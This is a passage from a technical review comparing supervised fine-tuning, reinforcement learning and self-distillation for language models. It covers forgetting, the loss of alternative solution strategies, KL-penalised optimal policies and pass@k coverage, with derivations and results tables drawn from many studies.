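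However, difficulty is hard to separate from familiarity. An example counted as easy or medium only if the model could already produce its answer, so removing hard examples also removed the answers least like the model's own output. Hou and colleagues similarly found that, in text, SFT worked better when they left out problems the model had never solved during RL and when the solutions came from a model closer to the one being trained. Both results are consistent with the idea that SFT does the most damage when it trains a model to give answers it would rarely have given.

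## What reinforcement learning does to the probabilities of different correct solutions

RL trains a model on solutions it already produces, so it avoids the unfamiliar answers that seem to cause much of the harm in SFT. But it can still change how often the model uses each solution. In theory, RL with a KL penalty raises the probability of every correct solution by the same factor, but in practice the solution that was more likely at the start tends to gain more.

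### The ideal result of RL with a KL penalty

For a given problem, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model writes solution y, π(y) the probability after training, and R(y) the reward. RL with a KL penalty maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β KL(π‖π₀)

Writing out the divergence and collecting terms gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β))]

The products π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) do not add up to one. Dividing them by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

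π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*)

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π\*. Z also cancels when one solution's probability is divided by another's:

π\*(A) / π\*(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] × exp((R(A) − R(B))/β)

If A and B earn the same reward, the last factor is 1 and they keep their original ratio.

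Suppose a starting model solves a problem with strategy A on 30% of attempts and with strategy B on 20%, and fails on the other 50%. Correct solutions receive a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. At β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the weight of each correct solution by e², or about 7.4. Dividing by Z then gives probabilities of 53% for A, 35% for B and 12% for wrong answers. The ratio of A to B is still 3 to 2. As β approaches zero, the probabilities approach 60% for A and 40% for B, the same mix as sampling from the starting model and discarding the wrong answers.

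An ideally trained model would therefore use as many strategies as its starting model across the same number of correct solutions. In the experiment by Lee, Kim and colleagues, however, the strategy count fell after GRPO training.

Many RL runs use no KL penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that, without the penalty, if a single text has the highest reward, the optimal policy is to write only that text. If several solutions tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them is optimal, including always writing the same one. Which mixture the model learns then depends on the path that training takes.

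### Why the likelier solution gains faster

A simple model of that path gives each solution its own score, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. If training follows the gradient of the average reward, the logit of solution i changes in proportion to

pᵢ × (rᵢ − average r)

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) uses this model to argue that RL favours solutions that are already common. The factor pᵢ appears because the model samples likelier solutions more often, so training reinforces them more often. In the example, A's logit initially rises at a rate of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and B's at 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, although both earn the same reward.

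Following these equations from the starting point gives the path below. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the speed but not the path.

| Accuracy | A and B if the ratio stays fixed | A and B in the softmax model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 30% and 20% | 30% and 20% |
| 88% | 53% and 35% | 60% and 28% |
| 99% | 59% and 40% | 82% and 17% |
| 99.9% | 60% and 40% | 93% and 7% |

B's probability rises at first as wrong answers become less likely, then falls as A's rises. Most of the fall comes when accuracy is already high and further training can raise it only slightly.

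Sinha and colleagues go too far in concluding that collapse onto one solution is inevitable, even with a KL penalty. As accuracy approaches 100%, the term (rᵢ − average r) approaches zero for correct solutions, so the drift slows. A KL penalty also adds a term to the gradient, and in this model the two terms balance only at π\*, where the original ratio is restored. Nicolicioiu and colleagues found this in a toy problem with 100 possible actions and two equally rewarded regions, where GRPO kept both regions at every positive β they tried. A language model's solutions share parameters instead of each having a separate logit, so the softmax model is a better guide to the direction of the drift than to its size.

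Chance also affects which strategies GRPO reinforces. A strategy with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups of eight rollouts (1 − 0.99⁸). In the other 92%, GRPO can reinforce A but not the rare strategy. If training draws ten such groups for a problem, the rare strategy has a 45% chance of never appearing. A few draws can therefore decide whether it becomes more or less probable. Rare strategies do better on problems where the usual one fails, because GRPO gives a correct rollout extra weight when it is the only one in its group.

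### When the objective itself favours one solution

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective produces collapse even with perfect optimisation. They also prove the ratio result, and the two claims are consistent because they define diversity as every high-reward solution having a high probability. If a starting model uses A 99 times as often as B, ideal RL preserves that imbalance, so the result is not diverse by their definition, even though the model has lost none of its variety among correct solutions. Changing β or reversing the order of the two models in the KL penalty makes no difference.

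Unequal rewards, however, create a new imbalance. At β = 0.05, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of two solutions' probabilities by e², or about 7.4, so 3 to 2 becomes 11 to 1. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, the same difference multiplies the ratio by more than 10⁴³. A solution with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in practice. This undermines the argument in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), based on the same formula, that a KL penalty prevents collapse because π\* gives some probability to everything the starting model could write.

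Two strategies can earn different average rewards even when an automatic check gives every correct solution a reward of 1, because the model may carry out one more reliably than the other. Suppose attempts with A succeed 90% of the time and attempts with B 80%. If training can change which strategy the model picks but not how well it carries out either, the average rewards are 0.9 and 0.8, and at β = 0.05 the ideal ratio of A to B rises by a factor of 7.4. If training can also eliminate the errors within each strategy, the ratio rises by a factor of only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. A harder strategy is therefore most at risk of losing probability when the model cannot learn to carry it out well.

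*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a real network may be unable to represent π\*. The objective then favours whichever distribution the network can represent that has the highest value of accuracy/β − KL(π‖π₀). Suppose a varied model reaches 97% accuracy at a divergence of 0.7, while a narrow one reaches 99% at a divergence of 3. The varied model scores higher at β = 0.04, but the narrow one scores higher at β = 0.001. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction, and how often it happens in language models is unknown.

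GX-Chen and colleagues also observed collapse in a language model. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to write either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several random seeds and values of β, all but one of the ordinary RL runs collapsed to a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the base model preferred. Unless the base model already gave one answer almost every time, these runs moved far from its original ratio of 1s to 2s. Its preference for 1 cannot explain the runs that settled on 2. Chance differences in sampling, amplified by later updates, are a more likely cause. The task is much simpler than choosing between mathematical strategies, but it shows that RL with a weak KL penalty can eliminate one of two equally rewarded answers.

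### Why RL can still generalise better

A model can lose strategies on its training problems and still do well elsewhere if training preserves its other abilities. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested whether RL and SFT preserve them by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. For RL they used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. For SFT on mathematics and chemistry they used correct solutions from two stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the methods at equal accuracy on the new task. As that accuracy rose, the RL models' scores on six tests of earlier abilities barely changed, while the SFT models' scores fell, most sharply after training on mathematics.

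To find out what determines forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues used an image network small enough to train hundreds of times. Its old task was to classify clothing. Its new task was to label handwritten digits as even or odd, and any even digit was an acceptable label for an even image. The divergence KL(π₀‖π), measured on the new task, predicted the loss on the old task with an R² of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit). Changes in the network's weights or activations had R² values of only 0.34 to 0.58. In the language models, the R² for the KL divergence was 0.71.

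How much the network forgot depended more on how far training moved its predictions than on the algorithm. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT forgot less than RL when they chose correct SFT labels as close as possible to the starting network's predictions. RL usually forgets less because it learns from the network's own outputs, which keeps it close to the starting network without anyone having to choose such labels.

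Shenfeld and colleagues support this with a theorem stating that RL converges to the always-correct distribution closest to the starting model. In the example with A and B, that distribution is 60% A and 40% B, with a divergence KL(π‖π₀) of 0.69, compared with 1.20 for always using A. The theorem would imply that RL preserves the ratio of A to B, but its proof assumes that each update fits the model almost exactly to its current correct solutions. When the softmax model is updated in small steps, A's share keeps growing past 60%. Shenfeld and colleagues also note that neural networks do not in general satisfy the theorem's assumptions about which distributions a model can represent.

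In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same difference in forgetting with four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction-following, general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, then tested it on the other two, on mathematics and on two safety datasets. SFT used correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and RL used GRPO with β = 0.05. The table gives changes in percentage points for the two largest models, where a negative loss is an improvement.

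| Model and training task | SFT: gain on task | SFT: average loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on task | GRPO: average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instruction-following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instruction-following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
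| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except for the Llama models trained on instruction-following. SFT on correct answers the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting, but regenerating those answers at the start of each pass through the data largely prevented it. Both results suggest the source of the training text matters more than the penalty.

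Some of the drop in performance after SFT may come from habits applied in the wrong setting rather than from lost abilities. After SFT on Countdown, the Llama 8B model's win rate against GPT-4 in ordinary conversation fell from 41.6% to zero, compared with 42.0% after RL. A score of zero suggests that the model may have treated ordinary requests like arithmetic puzzles. Shenfeld and colleagues also compared how models internally represent random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means the same structure as in the base model, RL models scored 0.94 and SFT models 0.56. SFT therefore changed more than the format of the answers, but this does not prove that the models lost an ability.

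The two studies disagree about how well divergence predicts forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 across models, methods and tasks. For example, GRPO on Countdown produced a divergence of 70.6 in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model without any average loss elsewhere. SFT on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's own answers to general-knowledge questions produced a divergence of only 3.0 but a loss of 14 points. The scale of the divergence varies between tasks, so divergence may be more useful for comparing training runs on the same task than for predicting forgetting in general.

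### Changes in internal features

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compared what SFT and RL change inside a model. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B with each method on the same mathematics dataset. SFT trained the models to imitate a teacher's full solutions, while RL rewarded only correct final answers, so the two methods again differed in the source of their training text.

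| | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Common-sense questions | Science questions (SciQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 26.0% | 20.1% | 78.5% |
| After SFT | 68.4% | 19.6% | 51.8% |
| After RL | 77.0% | 50.5% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% | 77.6% | 86.9% |
| After SFT | 69.2% | 30.1% | 79.4% |
| After RL | 71.4% | 76.1% | 90.7% |

The common-sense test has five options, so the smaller base model's score was no better than guessing. Part of its improvement after RL may come from learning to select an option properly. In the larger model, RL mostly preserved an existing ability that SFT damaged.

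Shi and colleagues then used sparse crosscoders, which are networks that describe the activations of several models using one shared set of features, with only a few active at a time. SFT created many features that were nearly unique to the trained model and weakened many of the base model's features. RL created far fewer new features and mostly adjusted the strength of shared ones. SFT's most distinctive features also appeared early and persisted, while RL's kept changing until late in training.

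To find the features behind RL's gains, the researchers took questions outside mathematics that an RL model answered correctly and its base model did not. Across five tests, 50 features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger were consistently more active after RL. Switching them off made the RL models fail on 14% to 46% of these questions, depending on the model and test. Strengthening them in the base models corrected 13% to 56% of their wrong answers.

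Part of this effect comes from the choice of questions. The RL models began with every answer right and the base models with every answer wrong, so any disturbance could only lower the RL models' scores and raise the base models' scores. Random guessing would correct 20% to 25% of the base models' answers on tests with four or five options. Six of the ten improvements were above 30%, and these are better evidence that RL strengthens useful abilities the base model already had.

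### Old abilities and alternative strategies

Chen, Razin and colleagues use a simulation to explain why RL retains old abilities even though it tends to concentrate on a few outputs. One peak of a probability distribution represents old knowledge and another represents the new task. When the trained distribution had a single peak, minimising the divergence used in RL lost slightly more of the old overlap than minimising the one used in SFT (0.70 against 0.64, on a scale where 1 is complete overlap). When it had two peaks, RL moved one to the new task and left the other almost intact, while SFT lost 0.12 of the old overlap. RL began to cause forgetting when the new task was very far from anything the model already did.

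In that simulation, the peaks stand for different tasks. In a real model, different tasks have different prompts, so making a translation more likely doesn't directly make a mathematical solution less likely. Two strategies for the same problem share a prompt, so once wrong answers have nearly disappeared, one strategy can become more likely only if the other becomes less likely.

Staying close to the starting model does little to protect a rare strategy. Suppose a model uses strategy A on 49% of attempts and B on 1%, and fails on the rest. If training raises accuracy to 100% and preserves the ratio of A to B, the divergence KL(π‖π₀) is 0.69, compared with 0.71 if it eliminates B entirely. The reverse divergence, which Shenfeld and colleagues used to predict forgetting, also rises by only about 0.07 when B is cut from 1% to 0.001%. RL can therefore preserve a model's other abilities while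 B becomes too rare to find.

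## Whether reinforcement learning narrows the set of problems a model can solve

A model can solve some problems only with a strategy it rarely uses. If RL makes that strategy so rare that sampling no longer finds it, the model can no longer solve those problems, even as its accuracy on the others rises. Researchers check for this by comparing coverage (pass@k at large k) before and after RL. Coverage fell in most of the comparisons below, but not on every task or in every model. Nearly all the comparisons used familiar kinds of problem.

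### Base models overtake RL models

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared publicly released RL models with their base models. The mathematics models included Llama 3.1 8B and versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which another group had trained with GRPO. The RL models solved more problems with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a US school competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23. Its RL version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

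Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH to see how this develops during training. They used eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. They tested the model on the training problems, 821 other Omni-MATH problems and MATH-500. They treat MATH-500 as out-of-domain, although it also consists of competition mathematics.

| GRPO steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Pass@256 | Other Omni-MATH problems: pass@1 | Pass@256 | MATH-500: pass@1 | Pass@256 |
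|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

On the other Omni-MATH problems, accuracy rose 14.9 points over the first 150 steps, while coverage fell 0.8 points. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy rose only another 3.2 points and coverage fell another 4.4. On MATH-500, coverage rose at first but finished 0.8 points below the base model, a difference of four problems.

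Coverage fell even on the training problems, although the reward never penalises a correct solution. A likely reason is that GRPO rarely samples a correct solution to the hardest problems, so it has little to reinforce there. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems keep changing what the model tends to generate, which can make those rare correct solutions even less likely.

Yue and colleagues also compared GRPO with five other RL algorithms. The comparison reflects fairly early training, since its GRPO scores are those of the 150-step checkpoint. Pass@256 on the other Omni-MATH problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, close to the base model's 69.1%. Three of the six algorithms scored slightly above the base model on those problems, and all six did on MATH-500. In these controlled runs, a clear loss of coverage appeared only with longer training.

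Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' coverage, because the checker looks only at the final answer, but they seem to explain little of the difference between the base and RL models. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved, with a success rate below 5%. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. In a similar check on AIME 2024, the base model had valid solutions for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the RL model for four of six.

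Differences in sampling explain only part of the RL model's lower coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised its temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Drawing 32 rollouts per problem during training instead of eight also helped a little. Training with a weak KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.001) gave about the same pass@1 as training without one, but a much lower pass@128.

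*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered correctly after RL but had previously got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token. Before RL, the model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts, and on average it succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts. RL had made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. However, GSM8K is easy for this model, so the experiment provides little evidence about problems that it could almost never solve.

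### Problems gained and lost

A model whose coverage falls overall can still become able to solve some new problems while losing the ability to solve others. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, counted both the gains and the losses. They gave each RL-trained model and its starting model the same questions in mathematics, science, programming, logic and general knowledge, with up to 16,384 attempts per question on some tasks. One of the models was ProRL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and went through an unusually long RL run. Its starting model had already been trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, so it was not a base model.

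| Model after RL | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2 1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

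For all eight models that Wu and colleagues tested, more questions became unsolvable after training than became solvable. The difference is small enough to be chance for Phi-4 and OLMo, but not for ProRL and Skywork. The narrowing in ProRL was still modest, as it could solve 93% of the questions its starting model could.

ProRL beat its starting model on two puzzle tasks when each had one attempt per problem, but more attempts erased its lead on one task and reversed it on the other. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL solved 96% with one attempt and the starting model solved 12%, but both solved all of them with 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting the legs of groups of animals, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt and the starting model solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts, the starting model solved 40% and ProRL solved 30%.

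The number of problems a model could no longer solve also grew with training. When Wu and colleagues trained ProRL's starting model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, its pass@256 on a set of olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7% over 300 steps. After 30 steps, the model could solve 13 problems that it couldn't solve before training, but it could no longer solve 22 others. By 300 steps, those numbers were 5 and 61.

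With thousands of attempts per problem, a problem can count as "lost" even if the starting model solved it only once, which would be of no use to anyone making a few attempts. A model that fails all 8,192 attempts probably has a success rate below 0.04%. Guessing also matters more than it did for Yue and colleagues, whose largest tests used about a thousand attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed evenly among them would almost certainly hit the right one within 8,192 attempts. On AIME 2024, the starting model solved 93.3% of the problems within that many attempts, and the first version of ProRL solved 83.3%. More varied guessing by the starting model could account for this gap of three problems.

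### Agent tasks and the sharpening tax

Mathematics and programming are common in pre-training data, which may be why base models have so much coverage there. Agent tasks, in which a model uses tools and reacts to the results over several turns, are much rarer in that data, so one might expect post-training to add abilities there. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Zeng et al., 2026) tested this with 14 pairs of base and post-trained models from the Gemma 4, Ministral 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families. The models had 3 to 35 billion parameters and made 128 attempts at each task.

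The three benchmarks were WebShop, the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), and ACEBench. In WebShop, a model searches a simulated shop for a product that matches a description. BFCL and ACEBench test tool use. All three score the model's actions, such as which product it bought, so a model gets no credit for guessing a final answer correctly.

The pattern is clearest in Gemma 4 31B. On WebShop, the post-trained version succeeded on about 40% of single attempts and the base model on about 18%, but the base model had the higher success rate once both were allowed more than about three attempts per task.

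| WebShop tasks, 128 attempts each | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved every time | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Solved sometimes | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Post-training made the model completely reliable on about a quarter of the tasks. It also removed 33.0% of the tasks from the model's coverage and added only 1.4%.

To summarise such changes in one number, Oh and colleagues first measure how much a model gains from repeated attempts:

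S(K) = [1 / (K − 1)] × Σₖ (pass@K − pass@k) / (1 − pass@1)

The sum runs from k = 1 to K − 1. S(K) is zero if further attempts never help, and it is larger when more first failures turn into successes later. The sharpening tax is the base model's value minus the post-trained model's:

Tax(K) = S_base(K) − S_post(K)

At 128 attempts, the tax was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model pair and benchmark. Coverage did not necessarily fall in those 36 cases, because the tax can be positive even when the post-trained model solves more tasks at every number of attempts. Suppose a base model solves 40% of tasks with one attempt, 60% with two and 70% with three. Then S(3) = ½ × (0.3 + 0.1) / 0.6, or 0.33. If the post-trained model solves 80% of tasks at the first attempt and no more after that, its S(3) is zero and the tax is 0.33.

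Oh and colleagues also report coverage itself, and those results are more mixed. The base model had higher coverage at 128 attempts in 26 of the 42 cases. By their 95% confidence intervals, the base model was clearly ahead in 18 cases, the post-trained model was clearly ahead in 13, and 11 were too close to call. Which model had higher coverage depended on model size and task, as these figures for Gemma 4 show.

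| Gemma 4 model | WebShop: base | WebShop: post-trained | BFCL: base | BFCL: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E4B | 48.6% | 65.2% | 27.0% | 38.5% |
| 12B | 78.0% | 54.6% | 47.0% | 74.0% |
| 26B-A4B | 76.4% | 46.8% | 62.5% | 81.0% |
| 31B | 87.6% | 56.0% | 90.5% | 83.5% |

The smallest model gained coverage on both benchmarks, probably because its base version often failed to write usable tool calls. The largest model lost coverage on both. The problem with the metric appears in the 12B model's BFCL results, where coverage rose by 27 points but the tax was still positive.

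These results cannot be attributed to RL alone, because the developers have not fully disclosed their training methods, which may combine SFT, training on human preferences and RL in unknown proportions.

Oh and colleagues ran the base models with a harness, which consists of a plain-text prompt explaining how to call tools and a program that reads the calls from the reply. The post-trained models used each benchmark's standard set-up. Without the harness, the Gemma 4 31B base model solved no BFCL tasks in 32 attempts; with it, the model solved 86.5%. On WebShop, the harness raised the base model's pass@32 from 38.8% to 78.4%, while the post-trained version's score rose only from 52.0% to 54.4%. The unequal set-up therefore doesn't explain the gap on WebShop, but the base model's wide coverage depends on a suitable prompt.

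The post-trained models that have a thinking mode were run with it switched off. Turning it on for two models on BFCL improved their scores, but the base models still caught up when the number of attempts was large. Raising the post-trained models' sampling temperature usually recovered some coverage, though hardly any in Gemma 4 31B.

A smaller experiment by Oh and colleagues isolates the effect of RL. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already had general post-training, on two grid puzzles: Sokoban, a box-pushing game, and FrozenLake, in which a player crosses ice and sometimes slips sideways. The table gives averages over five runs on 64 new puzzles of the same kind.

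| | Sokoban: pass@1 | Sokoban: pass@128 | FrozenLake: pass@1 | FrozenLake: pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 20.7% | 76.6% | 26.3% | 89.1% |
| After PPO | 46.5% | 55.0% | 63.7% | 74.1% |
| After GRPO | 36.5% | 55.3% | 63.4% | 77.8% |

Both algorithms roughly doubled accuracy but lowered coverage by 11 to 22 points. This is better evidence about RL than the 14 released pairs, though it covers one model and two simple games. Adapting the sampling temperature to each puzzle during training reduced the loss of coverage in both games, so the loss also depends on how RL is done.

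### When RL adds solvable problems

In ProRL, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) concluded that prolonged RL can expand the set of problems a model can solve. Their training method skips groups of rollouts that carry no learning signal. It also applies a KL penalty but periodically updates the reference model, so the penalty doesn't keep pulling the model back to its starting point.

The question-by-question counts support part of this conclusion. Of the 48 questions that ProRL gained, 39 were outside mathematics. On three families of puzzles, the first version kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts that Wu and colleagues tried. But overall the first version gained 36 questions and lost 163, a net loss of 127, the same as version 2. Four of the researchers who made these counts had also worked on ProRL, so the less favourable result did not come from a rival group.

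Some of ProRL's gains may also reflect better formatting. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report on a model from the same project, says that the starting model did poorly even on simple algebra and arithmetic puzzles, where its answers were badly formatted. After RL, the model solved these easily but still had room to improve on harder categories. The report's comparisons in mathematics and programming use pass@1, which cannot show whether coverage grew.

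*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) reports controlled experiments in which RL raised pass@128 above the base model's only under two conditions. The first was that pre-training had not covered the task so heavily that there was little left to gain. The second was that the RL problems were at the edge of the model's ability, because the model can already solve easier problems given enough attempts and never finds a success to learn from on problems that are too hard.

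This would explain why Yue and colleagues found no expansion in mathematics and programming, while studies of invented tasks often find it. The grammar experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues, in which RL enabled the model to solve new problems, seems to meet both conditions. The Sokoban and FrozenLake results also fit, because the model could already solve most of those puzzles given enough attempts. The conditions explain when coverage can grow, but not why it sometimes falls.

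*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) offers another explanation, based on timing, in which early RL exploits solutions the model already favours and can narrow its coverage, while prolonged RL encourages exploration and expands it. The checkpoints described above show the opposite order. Coverage on MATH-500 was highest after 150 steps of GRPO and lowest after 450. In the 300-step DAPO run, coverage on Minerva and on AIME 2025 rose slightly above its starting level at some intermediate checkpoints, then ended below it. Those runs may have been too short for coverage to expand, but ProRL's net loss suggests that long training does not reliably expand it.

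AI systems produced new mathematics in 2026, such as OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which Oh and colleagues cite. These results show that post-trained systems can find new strategies, but do not show which stage of training the strategies came from.

### Coverage after SFT and after RL

SFT can widen coverage in a way that RL cannot, by bringing in solutions that the model would never have written. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, August 2025) compared three released models with 7 billion parameters, giving each one 640 attempts at 60 AIME problems. The models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of it that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, and that fine-tuned version after further RL.

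Deng and colleagues conclude that SFT widens the range of problems a model can solve, while RL makes it more reliable at what it can already do. In their experiments, SFT raised pass@k well above the starting model's, and RL then raised pass@1 but not pass@k. After each stage, the model could no longer solve some problems that the previous model could, and the RL model failed on more problems in total than the SFT model.

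The comparison covers two successive stages of one pipeline, so it does not test SFT and RL under equal conditions. SFT came first and learned from a much stronger model's solutions, while RL learned only from the model's own attempts. A limit of 8,192 tokens per attempt may also have cut off some long solutions.

Wu and colleagues ran a better-matched comparison. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SFT and another with DAPO on the same mathematics dataset, then gave each model 256 attempts per problem.

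| Pass@256 | Before training | After SFT | After DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 50.0% | 63.3% | 56.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.5% |
| MATH-500 | 96.4% | 99.0% | 95.2% |
| Minerva | 63.2% | 66.9% | 55.1% |
| Olympiad problems | 78.2% | 81.8% | 72.9% |

On a sixth set, AIME 2024, SFT left coverage unchanged and DAPO raised it. The order could reverse when the models had a single attempt, as on Minerva, where DAPO scored 40.8% and SFT 36.0%.

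Here SFT and DAPO started from the same model and used the same problems, but SFT learned from written solutions and DAPO only from checks of the model's own answers. The source of the solutions seems to matter more than the SFT loss. When Rath and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model on its own correct solutions, its pass@32 was no better than with GRPO. Wider coverage in mathematics also does not show that a model keeps its other abilities, and SFT on mathematics damaged those abilities in several of the experiments described earlier.

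### Lower coverage and performance on new problems

Accuracy gains from RL do not always carry over to new subjects. Hu and colleagues found this when they compared a wide range of released RL models with their base models, and again when they trained models on one subject at a time. But a model that is no better at law after RL on mathematics has not necessarily lost any of the approaches to legal questions that it had before.

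Lower coverage on familiar problems does not prove worse OOD performance either. One reason is that a model can stop solving a problem but still have the method for it. Suppose a model correctly reads an ambiguous question on 5% of attempts. With 100 attempts, it almost certainly gets the answer at least once. If RL makes the model always choose the misreading it usually chose before, it will never solve that question again, but its mathematical methods are intact and will work on new problems with clear wording.

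Whether the base model or the RL model solves more problems also depends on how many attempts each gets. For example, a base model might succeed on 10% of its attempts at every problem in a new set. After RL, it might succeed on half of its attempts at 70% of the problems and never solve the rest.

| Attempts per new problem | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 35% |
| 8 | 57% | 70% |
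| 32 | 97% | 70% |

The RL model no longer solves nearly a third of the problems, yet it is the better choice for anyone who makes fewer than about a dozen attempts. The base model is better only for someone who can make many attempts and reliably recognise a correct one.

Measured coverage and OOD accuracy can also move in different directions. In the GRPO run by Yue and colleagues, coverage fell by 5.2 points on new problems from the training source. On MATH-500 it fell by only 0.8 points, while pass@1 more than doubled. The MATH-500 result is weak evidence, because the benchmark is similar to the training problems and the base model's coverage there was already close to 100%.

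A model can lose a strategy during RL without its coverage falling, so steady coverage would not prove that RL does no harm. None of the coverage comparisons in mathematics, programming or agent tasks selected problems on which the model's usual approach fails, so none of them directly tests whether RL makes a model less able to solve such problems.

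## Self-distillation on tasks with several valid strategies

In June 2026, Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested what happens when some of a model's solutions stop working. They trained language models with GRPO or self-distillation to find routes through graphs, then tested them on graphs with some routes cut. With one attempt on intact graphs, the self-distilled models did about as well as the GRPO models or better, but they solved almost none of the cut graphs.

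### How a model learns from its own correct solutions

The experiments use the version of self-distillation described earlier, in which the teacher receives one of the student's own correct rollouts, called the demonstration, and scores the student's text token by token. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced this method as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO).

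The teacher's signal can penalise a correct solution. Suppose a graph has two valid routes, one through nodes named after birds and one through nodes named after fruits. The student takes the fruit route, and the demonstration takes the bird route. Because the teacher has the bird route in its prompt, it may give "pigeon" a higher probability as the first step than the student did, and "plum" a lower one. Training then makes the fruit route less likely, even though it is correct. GRPO would have given both routes the same reward.

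Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on science questions and tool use with Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. SDPO averaged about 70% accuracy, compared with about 67% for a carefully tuned version of GRPO, and its answers were less than a third as long. The accuracy figures are pass@1 scores, so they don't show whether the models kept alternative solutions.

### The distribution that self-distillation aims for

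Ideal RL with a KL penalty keeps the original ratio between two equally rewarded solutions. Nicolicioiu and colleagues derive the corresponding result for self-distillation. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model writes solution y, and π₀(y|d) the probability when its prompt also contains demonstration d. Their version of self-distillation minimises

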